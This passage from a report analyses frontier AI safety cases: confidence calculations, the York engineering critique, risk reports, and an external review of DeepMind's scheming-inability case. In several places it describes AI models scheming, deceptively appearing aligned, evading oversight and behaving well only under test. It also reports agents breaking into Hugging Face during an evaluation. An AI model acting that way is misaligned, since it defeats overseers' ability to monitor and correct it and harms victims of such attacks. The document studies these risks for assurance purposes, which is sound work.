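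Barrett and colleagues tried this on claim C2.2, that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyber-attacks. Goemans and colleagues had supported it with monitoring and two protocols, and Feakins later objected that this was evidence without an argument. Barrett and colleagues had by then invented an argument for it. The developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days, and in seven days such an attack would do no more than $1 billion of harm. The seven days consist of three steps:

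- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.

The steps add up to seven days only if each starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the side-claim states that there is no delay between them. A reviewer can now question that claim, for example by asking what happens if the monitoring team raises the alarm on a Friday night.

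The template had no claim that the harm done before a shutdown would be acceptable, and the $1 billion limit is an attempt to supply one. In the example, it rests on a record of past attacks, none of which cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after detection. This support is weak because past attackers did not have the new model and the record leaves out losses before detection. Barrett and colleagues stress that the details are hypothetical and the argument is not strong, and they point out that it covers only financial harm. But a critic can dispute a sum of money and a deadline much more easily than the words "no risk".

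The evidence at the bottom has to carry enough weight. One measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Here P(C) is how probable the reviewer thought the claim was before seeing the evidence, and P(C | E) is how probable it seems afterwards. The measure is zero if the evidence leaves the probability unchanged. If the evidence raises it from 50% to 90%, the measure is about 0.26 (using base-10 logarithms), which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm".

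A second piece of evidence therefore helps most when it differs in kind from the first. After 200 kettles have switched off in time, another 200 identical tests add little, but inspecting the switch's design would add more. For the monitoring claim, Barrett and colleagues suggest combining automated searches of dark-web chat groups with reports from companies' security centres. The reports are valuable to the extent that they catch attacks the searches miss. Assurance 2.0 does not specify how much weight is enough, so developers would have to set their own threshold.

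### The search for defeaters

In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves its claim and every claim above it unsupported. Barrett and colleagues attached two defeaters to their short argument. The first is that attackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks, which makes detection within a day doubtful. The second is that executives under pressure to keep a product online may ignore the emergency protocol, even if it worked well in a drill.

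Either problem would invalidate the safety case until someone resolved it. The developer could address the first by reducing the model's ability to carry out novel attacks, and the second by giving an independent authority oversight of the shutdown decision. These fixes would change the model and the company rather than the wording of the safety case. They best illustrate the study's more encouraging finding, that assessing confidence improves a safety case even when the resulting number is unreliable.

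A developer with many defeaters also has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues propose a score:

Priority = (probability that the defeater is real + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the developer can weight them differently. With illustrative figures, slow detection gets a score of (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the ignored protocol gets (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team would start with detection. The gains hardly affect the order because they are much smaller than the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues advise trying several sets of weights.

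Barrett and colleagues want the team writing the safety case, other staff at the company, and outsiders all to look for defeaters. They compare this to a trial, where the prosecution and the defence are both biased but in opposite directions. They think the search cannot be credible without outsiders, but AISI's own method, published the same month, let the developer choose between its own staff and a third party for the red team.

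Some doubts will remain after the search, and the developer has to assess the risk from each and decide whether to accept it. The developer relies on monitoring for novel attacks because nobody can foresee them, but monitoring may fail. To assess the risk of that failure, the developer would have to estimate the damage from an unforeseeable attack. Barrett and colleagues found no procedure for this in Assurance 2.0. They suggest arguing instead that society could withstand the attack, but that argument is no easier to make.

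### A panel of simulated experts

Someone also has to estimate how likely each of the lowest-level claims is to be true. This is easy for a claim that only reports a test score, but much harder for a forecast, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable product.

The Delphi method is a common way to get such forecasts. Experts give estimates, see a summary of the panel's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and contacts to assemble a panel, so they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to play 50 experts in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. The simulated panel went through up to five rounds and stopped early if the estimates came close together. Experts whose answers stayed steady from round to round counted for more in the final average.

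They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. They then used it to assess the template's eight defeaters. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% probability of being real, and gave 19% to the eighth, the worry that a model might scheme its way past fine-tuning.

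When Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times, the estimates for each defeater typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. They regard this as a major advantage over human experts, because an outsider can repeat the procedure and get nearly the same answer. That answer can still be wrong. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people. Success on Metaculus is also limited support, because those questions had clear yes-or-no outcomes and a defeater such as "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" has none. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to use human experts in the near future, perhaps with help from models.

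### Why confidence shrinks

The last stage combines the estimates into a figure for the whole argument. Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

This is the product method. If the subclaims may be related, the developer can add up the doubts instead. Ten subclaims with 5% doubt each give a total doubt of 50%, so confidence in the whole claim is at least 50%. It is exactly 50% in the worst case, where no two subclaims are ever false together. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding the doubts gives a valid lower bound on confidence without it.

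They applied both methods to the seven-day argument, with invented figures in place of the panel's. Each of the three steps depends on its evidence and on a side-claim, for example that a drill of the emergency protocol resembles a real emergency:

| Part of the argument | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
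| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between the steps | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the confidence guaranteed by the sum of doubts is 0.

The inputs are invented, so these results are weak evidence about any real system. Running the calculation backwards is more informative. To reach 95% confidence in this one small part of the template, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements, whichever method it used. For an argument with 100 elements, the product method would require about 99.95% confidence in each. It is hard to imagine what evidence could make anyone 99.3% sure that a company's executives will act against its commercial interests. For the most serious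 risks, even 95% confidence would probably be too low.

The methods also usually calculate lower confidence when a writer improves an argument by replacing one vague step with several explicit ones, each open to a small doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allowed assessors to correct for this by hand, but this brings back the subjectivity that the calculation was supposed to reduce. They had already warned that the figures meant little in absolute terms and were mainly useful for comparing versions of an argument, a conclusion that Barrett and colleagues also reached.

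Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, went further that December and stopped recommending either method for general use. The right calculation, they now think, depends on why an argument has several subclaims. The table shows three possibilities for two subclaims held at 95% and 90%:

| Role of the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the whole |
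|---|---|---|
| Successive steps that must all work | Multiply the confidences, or add the doubts | 85.5%, or at least 85% |
| Independent evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.5% |
| Separate hazards of equal weight | Average the confidences | 92.5% |

They take their example of successive steps from Barrett and colleagues' seven-day argument. The old methods still suit that argument, so its low figure stands, given its inputs. But it no longer follows that confidence in the complete template would drop towards zero. The template's split between conventional and novel attacks, for instance, looks more like separate hazards than successive steps. The developer would then need to decide how much of the total risk comes from novel attacks, which is also unknown.

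An average can also be too reassuring. If a developer is 95% confident about each of ten equally weighted hazards, the new method gives 95% overall, but the chance that the developer is right about all ten is about 60% if they are independent. The lower figure is the relevant one for an executive who expects the system to encounter all ten hazards eventually.

### Safety cases that change with the system

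Even a well-founded figure would soon be out of date, because developers retrain their models and users find new uses for them. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, proposes a system for keeping a safety case current. It also uses a cyber template as its example. This is not evidence that AISI commissioned or advised the work, because anyone can build on a published template without speaking to its authors.

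The term "dynamic safety cases" comes from safety engineering. Denney, Pai and Habli introduced it, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). Ibrahim Habli later co-wrote York's BIG Argument. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds.

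*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review led by Australia's national science agency, covers 112 studies. According to the review, Cârlan and colleagues connect the claims in a safety case to indicators like these and to the system's current state. Software can then do part of the revision.

For example, suppose a model solved 8 of 40 hacking challenges at release, and the developer set the danger level at 12. Six months later, somebody publishes a free tool that lets the same model solve 14. The indicator has crossed its limit, so the software flags the claim that the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level, along with every claim that depends on it, for the safety team to review. A change to the system, such as giving the model a web browser, can also trigger a review without a new score, because the old tests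 were run before the change.

Lee and colleagues explain why this matters more for AI than for aircraft, whose software stays fixed after certification. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when the model changes, so its safety case could become invalid overnight.

The approach would also help with the seven-day argument, in which revising the safety case takes five of the seven days. Software that immediately identified the affected claims might shorten the revision considerably. Barrett and colleagues suggest that future researchers also use such indicators to update the confidence figures. But an indicator covers only what somebody thought to measure, so a new kind of attack might leave every reading normal. Executives could also fail to act on a warning even if it came sooner.

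### The dispute over numbers

People who argue about numbers in safety cases often mean different things by them, either the amount of risk a claim allows or how confident anyone should be that the claim is true. Goemans and colleagues had called a qualitative limit on risk "the most intellectually honest" choice for the time being, but were more open to numbers for confidence. They thought developers would rarely be completely sure of a claim, and that probabilities might let people compare the confidence frontier AI requires with the standard in other safety-critical industries.

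Testing alone cannot show that an aircraft meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so aircraft engineers combine it with prior confidence in the software. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how that confidence reduces the testing needed. If engineers are already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, then *n* hours of testing without a failure support a prediction of roughly another 10*n* hours without one. At first they need assurance only for a few aircraft over a few months, and those flights then supply further evidence. About 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to start.

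In this method, the confidence figure reduces the testing needed, but it depends on a near-complete understanding of the system. Developers of frontier models lack that understanding, so they could not reduce their testing just by adopting the 95% figure.

Safety engineers also disagree among themselves. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Thirteen had negative views of numerical methods for assessing confidence, and only one had a positive view. Graydon and Holloway had examined 12 such methods and found that every one could produce implausible results. Goemans and colleagues were more optimistic about these methods than most of the engineers.

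Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too, as when decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. They also describe how numbers misled managers before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. The managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold.

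Barrett and colleagues' results only partly support Goemans and colleagues' caution about numerical limits. The inputs were guesses, and a precise total would have made them look more reliable than they were. But the study also shows the problem with a vague limit. An executive who reads that a system poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk cannot tell what the claim rules out. Barrett and colleagues suggest stating the largest acceptable probability of losing more than a given sum of money or number of lives. This claim is weaker than "no risk", so a developer might be able to support it with more confidence.

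They did not test that idea. They calculated how confident one can be in an argument, and left for later research a version in which the claim itself includes a probability. The study is good evidence against relying on a single confidence score for a frontier AI safety case, but it has little bearing on the numerical targets that aircraft engineers use. A team that overlapped with this one later reviewed a safety case by Google DeepMind. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the team recommended asking developers how confident they were in the main claim, or at least which parts of the case they considered weakest, which developers can answer without giving a number.

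## The York critique of frontier AI safety cases

Before the Bletchley summit, safety engineers at the University of York had asked policymakers to require safety cases for AI. In 2026, York researchers Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan complained in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the people now writing these safety cases used the term but not enough of the method. They presented the paper at a conference on safe and ethical AI, and the proceedings came out in July.

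The York critique lists 13 documents by AISI, GovAI, AI companies and others, and calls this literature "alignment safety cases". The label is slightly misleading, since the cyber inability template deals with human attackers rather than a model's goals. The critique adds that none of the works it cites had gone through formal peer review, probably because people in the field work so fast.

### Borrowed authority

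The critique starts from the reasons that AI researchers give for using safety cases. Clymer and colleagues introduce them as a method that six British industries use, and Buhl and colleagues mention nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning in three steps:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Techniques from those industries can carry over to frontier AI.
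3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

Step 2 supports the conclusion only if developers adopt the other industries' techniques. If they take just the name and the general idea, the experience of those industries gives no reason to trust the result. The York researchers think that, in that case, developers should describe their work as presenting evidence at release and stop using the older term.

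York's argument is sound but needs a stricter test than the one it gives. As York words it, the reasoning fails if "no relevant safety case techniques" carry over, but the frontier papers use several, including CAE, GSN and defeaters. The objection must therefore be that the papers left out the techniques that matter most. There is little evidence that safety cases work in any industry, and no good evidence about which techniques make them effective. York relies on standards and engineering experience, which are reasonable guides but can't settle the question.

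Buhl and colleagues also give reasons for using safety cases that depend less on the record of other industries. Writing out an argument exposes gaps in it. Developers can adapt a safety case to new kinds of model when regulators don't yet know what rules to write. The developer, who knows the most about the system, also has to justify its safety. These benefits could remain even if a safety case for a chatbot looked quite unlike one for a nuclear reactor.

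### Safety at release and through life

York's most important criticism is that the frontier papers justify the safety of a finished model at release, whereas safety engineers justify safety from design to retirement, a practice called through-life assurance. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aerospace. Engineers test how a bird strike affects a propeller, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its development, rather than because it stayed in the air during tests.

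The difference matters because a developer can't easily reverse some choices. It can filter information about pathogens out of the training data before it trains a model, but afterwards it has to rely mostly on guardrails. A developer might also choose a design that performs better but reasons in a form that people can't read. Testing the model at release would not make its reasoning readable to monitors.

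Three of the papers that York criticises differ in how much of a model's life they cover:

| Paper | Before and during training | At release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | They say their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. | The main subject | Auditors monitor the system and revoke its certificate if the safety case fails. |
| Buhl and colleagues | The developer sketches the argument, uses it to choose safeguards and keeps records. | The main example | The developer tracks indicators and updates the safety case. |
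| Goemans and colleagues | They call assurance at this stage important but leave it out. | The main subject | The developer monitors for new attacks, revises the safety case and can take the system offline. |

York's criticism is fairest to Clymer and colleagues, who write that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions", though they include internal deployment, such as testing a model in a less secure environment than before. It is least fair to Buhl and colleagues, who share York's position in wanting safety "embedded in the design of the system rather than tagged on at the end". York acknowledges that Buhl and colleagues cover these steps briefly; they give a single page of general advice.

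Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case covering every risk across a system's life did not seem feasible in 2024. Irving's plan for the AI Security Institute, posted that August, covered a "training or deployment context", so the institute had not limited safety cases to deployment.

York's criticism is therefore partly right. None of the three papers works through an example from design to retirement, but all three provide for what happens after release. York's point about earlier stages became stronger when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, because a safety case that began at public release would have come too late to cover the break-in.

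The comparison with aircraft is limited because an aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker part will change the strength of a wing, while a developer that filters its training data has to test the model to find out what it can't do. Even a good through-life safety case for a frontier model would therefore depend more on late tests than one for an aircraft.

York also objects to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as the "pretraining safety case" that it finds in the method paper by Hilton and colleagues. Separate cases do create a risk that the team filtering the data will rely on the guardrails to catch whatever it misses, while the guardrail team assumes that the filter has removed the worst material. But York's own example also has separate branches for development, deployment and the period afterwards, joined under a single goal. Separate safety cases would need an overall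 argument to connect them in the same way.

### Hazard and risk analysis

A safety case is supposed to be based on a risk assessment. Without one, it may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. Feakins and colleagues think the frontier papers may have this problem, because they start with a few catastrophes and dangerous capabilities and include too little about how to find and reduce other hazards.

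Clymer and colleagues count harm as a catastrophe only above a certain size. York gives the example of a model with a wrongly specified goal, and asks whether the goal becomes a hazard only when the damage could reach that size, and who decides. A model's habit of flattering its users could also do psychological harm without coming near the threshold.

But Clymer and colleagues do have a method of risk analysis, modeled on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering technique for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The developer defines the whole system, lists unacceptable outcomes and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into parts, such as a model and the classifier that monitors it, and assesses what each part could do alone. Finally, it assesses what the parts could do together, to find accidents that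 a check of individual components would miss.

Goemans and colleagues suggest FMEA or STPA for checking that a developer has found every major kind of risk, but don't carry out either. They took their risk models mainly from earlier research and from AISI.

The York researchers are right that these papers recommend hazard analysis more than they practise it. The papers' narrow focus on catastrophic risks is easier to defend. Buhl and colleagues chose it because companies' safety frameworks concentrate on those risks, and they wrote that safety cases could cover others too. A developer can analyse one catastrophic risk thoroughly and leave flattery to be addressed outside the safety case, provided someone takes responsibility for it.

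### Fixed standards and risk cases

Clymer and colleagues recommend turning guidelines for safety cases into "hard standards" wherever possible. The York researchers reply that hard standards are rigid, whereas a safety case changes as the system does. British regulators adopted safety cases so that they could set goals and let each company argue that it had met them.

York describes the proposal correctly, but the objection is weak. Clymer and colleagues have in mind rules like the aviation requirement that a navigation system locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles with a specified reliability. Their AI example is Anthropic's promise to secure a model's weights if the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. They justify this rule with a short argument that a model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself, or if its weights are secure and the company monitors what it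 does on its servers. They want an explicit argument like this for every hard standard, and they would keep broader assessments as well.

Other industries also combine standards with safety cases. York recommends industry standards for frontier AI and cites ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, as a model.

Buhl and colleagues go further than Clymer and colleagues, suggesting that regulators could "continuously replace safety cases with precise rules as the frontier moves". Regulators would identify good practices from safety cases for the newest models, then require those practices for later models of similar capability. York's warning about rigidity applies better to this proposal, but Buhl and colleagues had already warned that rules go out of date and are slow to change.

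York's other historical objection is to risk cases, which argue that a system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues say that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that these were originally meant to replace safety cases. Clymer and colleagues would instead have reviewers read both.

The difference weakens York's argument. Clymer and colleagues know that Haddon-Cave wanted to change safety cases into risk cases after the Nimrod crash, but they propose instead that the developer and a team of outside experts answer each other over several rounds. Regulators would fund the outside team to put in at least as much expert effort as the developer.

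The Ministry of Defence could sensibly reject a replacement for safety cases and still accept a second document that challenges them. The York researchers don't explain why the ministry rejected the idea, so readers can't tell whether its reasons would apply to a second document. They are right that Clymer and colleagues give little detail about their version, but the ministry's rejection doesn't show that this version would fail. Bloomfield and Rushby, who are also safety engineers, recommend counter-cases for much the same purpose.

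The York critique also makes two smaller objections, to claim C2.2 in the cyber template and to the phrase "national security safety case". It argues that the phrase would surprise safety engineers because safety and security have traditionally had separate cases.

### York's alternative

Feakins and colleagues propose starting with three definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards:

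| Term | Definition | For a kettle | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The heating element | Knowledge of how to make a pathogen |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | Someone switches the kettle on empty, and it overheats. | The chatbot gives a user a working recipe. |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The chance of a fire, and how bad it would be | The chance of an outbreak, and how many people would die |

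York does not consistently distinguish hazards from hazardous events. It describes deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones, as a hazardous event in one place and a hazard in another. The distinction affects what a developer should do. Filtering the training data addresses the hazard, while teaching the chatbot to refuse only makes the hazardous event less likely.

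The developer's first duty is to eliminate the hazard. If that is impossible, it reduces the risk by changing the system's design or operation, or by limiting the consequences. Some risk always remains. The developer documents what it did, and a "risk owner", who is responsible for the decision, either accepts the residual risk or pays for more safety work.

York applies this to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The training data is too large for a developer to remove everything relevant, so the hazard remains. The developer can train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer can add deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. The risk owner might then accept the model's greater tendency to flatter people, a side effect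 of training on human feedback.

The example is incomplete because accepting flattery, a side effect of the training, does not settle the CBRN risk. Someone still has to estimate how often dangerous answers get through and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

British safety law has a rule for such decisions, which is that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk owner may refuse a further safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In symbols, the owner may refuse when

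C ≫ Δp × S

where *C* is the cost of the measure, *Δp* is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and *S* is the severity of the harm in money. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a £10 billion accident by one in a million. The benefit is £10,000. An owner should probably still pay £15,000 for it, but could refuse to pay £5 million.

York recognises that this is awkward for AI, because the severity of human extinction might seem infinite. It suggests that ALARP eases the problem, but ALARP cannot solve it alone. Under the formula, if *S* is infinite, any reduction in probability has infinite value, so the owner could never reject a measure as too expensive. Somebody has to put a finite value on the worst outcome or set a level of risk above which nobody may release the system.

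Buhl and colleagues had already described such a scheme. Many industries treat the highest risks as unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing them, apply ALARP to a middle range, and require no further reduction of the lowest. York's alternative is therefore closer to GovAI's paper than the critique's tone suggests.

### A safety argument for two hazardous events

The York researchers also drew a GSN diagram of what a better safety case might look like. In the published version, Feakins and colleagues start with the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. Context boxes let the developer define each term. The operational context could be, for example, part of a critical transport network or a service open to the public.

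The argument then addresses each hazardous event that the developer has identified. York lists two, CBRN-related output and deceptive alignment, followed by "etc". A marker shows that the developer must separately justify its confidence that the list is complete. This is useful, but the diagram doesn't show how to search for missing events. York's example therefore has the same gap as the papers it criticises and, like theirs, its top goal covers only catastrophes.

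Each event has a goal under it stating that the developer has "sufficiently controlled" the risk. The argument then divides the controls between development, deployment and the period after deployment. For CBRN output, the developer filters the training data, trains the model not to reveal what it has learned, restricts access and monitors what the model produces. This division is the biggest improvement on the cyber template, because a reader can see at once if a company has done nothing before release.

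At the bottom is the evidence. York leaves most of the figures as "X%" for the developer to fill in. The table gives six examples and the doubt that would remain with each:

| Hazardous event | Evidence in York's diagram | What the developer would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN output | Filtering the data cut harmful outputs by X% compared with earlier models. | The remaining outputs would not help an attacker. |
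| CBRN output | Red-teamers needed more than X hours to find a jailbreak. | Real attackers would give up sooner. |
| CBRN output | Users without verification have limited access. | Attackers cannot steal or borrow verified accounts. |
| Deceptive alignment | Training made the model's written reasoning X% more faithful to how it reaches its answers. | The model cannot plan a deception without writing it down. |
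| Deceptive alignment | The model showed awareness of its situation in under X% of examples. | The researchers' tools can detect such awareness. |
| Deceptive alignment | Monitors detected unfaithful reasoning with X% accuracy compared with human reviewers. | The human reviewers could recognise it themselves. |

Filling in the blanks with real numbers would not remove these doubts. York mentions a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who reported that deliberative alignment reduced scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could enter this in the diagram as a reduction of more than 90%. But even at a rate of 0.5%, a model that met a million comparable situations in a year would scheme in 5,000 of them. Whether that is "sufficiently controlled" depends on how much harm each instance could do, which the diagram doesn't include.

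The figure also depends on other evidence in the diagram. If the model could tell that researchers were testing it, it might have behaved well only for the test. The evidence about situational awareness is meant to address this, but it supports a different goal, and nothing connects the two. York's example needs an argument here, although York had criticised the cyber template for offering evidence without one.

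Evidence for a safety case is also easier to imagine than to collect. In his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic recalls that his team had worked on such cases for more than two years and had prepared detailed ones for hypothetical models. The team worked out exactly what security infrastructure and interpretability evidence it had only when it had to deal with current models. Bowman says this changed the team's focus "quite dramatically". York's diagram has not yet been tested against current models.

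### Greenblatt's objection

Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers should focus on safety cases. Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, argues that writing a safety case harms researchers' reasoning because they have to look for reasons why a model is safe. He expects commercial pressure to make this worse, because a company that could not write a good safety case would very likely release the model anyway, and so would want a document that made it look as good as possible.

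He proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. Each report would gather the strongest evidence for and against danger, including security incidents, cases of misbehaviour, broken commitments and interviews with employees. It would also identify risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. Outside experts without a financial interest would review the report and comment on anything the company had removed before publication.

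Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing bad practice. A proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, which is much of what he wants. They see his complaint as a version of the old worry about paper safety, and think it supports their criticism of the frontier papers.

The reply rebuts the claim that safety cases must lead to biased reasoning, but it doesn't answer the point about incentives. An offshore operator has a reason to write an honest safety case because HSE can refuse to accept a poor one. If no one can stop a model's release, one should expect bad practice, however good the textbook method is. York partly recognises this when it lists governance infrastructure, such as the offshore regulations, as a subject for future research.

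Greenblatt considers a stronger objection to his view, that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the evidence is weak, the conclusion of a safety case is that the company cannot show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause, whereas a risk report with the same evidence may sound like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but doubts that a poor safety case would provoke strong action. He would accept a safety case inside a risk report, where others could criticise it.

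York's concern about missing hazards also applies to risk reports. Anthropic's first risk report was 104 pages long and covered a set of catastrophic risks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety framework, finds that the report omits important risks and proposes that future reports include a section on "Risks Not Considered", with reasons for leaving them out. A hazard log, where engineers record each hazard and what they have done about it, would serve much the same purpose.

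### Khlaaf and West on risk thresholds

Khlaaf and West had made a harsher criticism a year before York's, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", arguing that these groups have taken over terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" while weakening the standards behind them. Both worked at the AI Now Institute, but the criticism came partly from within assurance research, since Heidy Khlaaf had earlier co-written the Adelard templates that influenced the cyber inability template.

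The York researchers are mainly concerned about the military use of AI. A commander who hears that a system has a safety case may assume it meets military safety standards, when the developer has only argued that the model lacks some general capability.

Khlaaf and West base much of their argument on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of ordinary life. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both measure the risks and choose the limits.

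The York critique faults Google DeepMind's safety framework for basing a robustness target on a safety case. In safety engineering, the target comes first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. The critique also objects to promises that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because companies don't define the phrase or attach a number to the promise.

As a contrast they offer safety integrity levels (SILs), which specify how reliable a safety function must be:

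| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Feakins and colleagues also suggest SILs as a model for AI, although they mention long-standing reservations about them. The reduction in scheming from over 10% to under 1% is more than tenfold, which is enough for SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires at least a 10,000-fold reduction. The comparison is loose, because a rate of bad behaviour in tests is not the failure rate of a safety device, but it gives some idea of how far an impressive-sounding result may be from what engineers expect of critical equipment.

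The cyber template partly answers the charge about thresholds. Goemans and colleagues call choosing an acceptable risk a "normative exercise" and assume that someone outside the safety case will do it. Buhl and colleagues likewise write that regulators typically set the objectives where regulation exists. Both papers are consistent with Starr's division of labour. But no public authority had set the limits, so in practice companies used their own. Khlaaf and West's criticism is therefore more convincing when applied to the companies than to these two papers.

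They are less convincing when they treat tests of dangerous capabilities as largely speculative and outside proper safety engineering. They wrote this in April 2025, and the Hugging Face break-in has since shown that AI agents can carry out a serious cyber-attack that nobody asked for. The specific context they insist on is also easier to define for a military targeting aid, which has a defined job, than for a public chatbot. York is more accommodating. It accepts that a model's capabilities can be sources of harm, and wants engineers to adapt their methods to them.

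### Contact with AISI

The York paper belongs to the most distant category on the scale of closeness, published comment without contact. No AI safety institute co-wrote it, and its acknowledgements mention only a grant from the British research funder UKRI. Khlaaf and West's relationship with AISI belongs to the same category. They name the institute when criticising its approach to testing.

Feakins and colleagues call for "stronger collaboration" between safety engineers and experts on frontier AI. They cite the study by Barrett and colleagues as work they could build on, but do not mention that Buhl and Hilton had advised Barrett's team. Some of the exchange the York researchers wanted had therefore already taken place without them.

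AISI does not seem to have answered the critique publicly. In April 2026, a month after the preprint appeared, the newest post on AISI's safety cases page was still from February 2025.

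## The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Most of the papers from AISI and its partners had described hypothetical systems, so this safety case gave assurance researchers a real model and its test results to examine. Six reviewers, including Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, published their review in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

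### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers never intended. It had in mind a model that works inside the company and sabotages code, research or decisions. The argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
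2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant facts about one's deployment and use them. Stealth is the ability to evade oversight. DeepMind supported step 1 with earlier research and a comparison in which ordinary oversight usually stops human employees from sabotaging a company.

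For step 2 it relied on five tests of whether a model can pursue a hidden objective without raising suspicion, and eleven tests of whether a model can reason about its own situation and act on what it learns. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five and two of the eleven, according to DeepMind's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). DeepMind concluded in the report that the model was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm.

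Step 2 has a built-in backup, because a model that lacks either ability fails the condition in step 1. Suppose DeepMind is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks awareness (invented figures). If the two judgments are independent, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99

Step 1 has no such backup. If DeepMind is only 70% confident in it, the argument supports its conclusion with about 69% confidence (0.7 × 0.99). Better tests would hardly raise this figure, so the theory of what a model needs in order to do harm deserves at least as much scrutiny as the test scores.

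### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. People from Arcadia Impact's taskforce, City St George's and the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI wrote the review.

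DeepMind clarified what it meant by its main claim before the project started, and could comment on a draft near the end. This barely counts as advice on the scale of closeness. Two AISI employees had helped Barrett's earlier team with its study of the cyber template, but the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case do not thank anyone from an AI safety institute.

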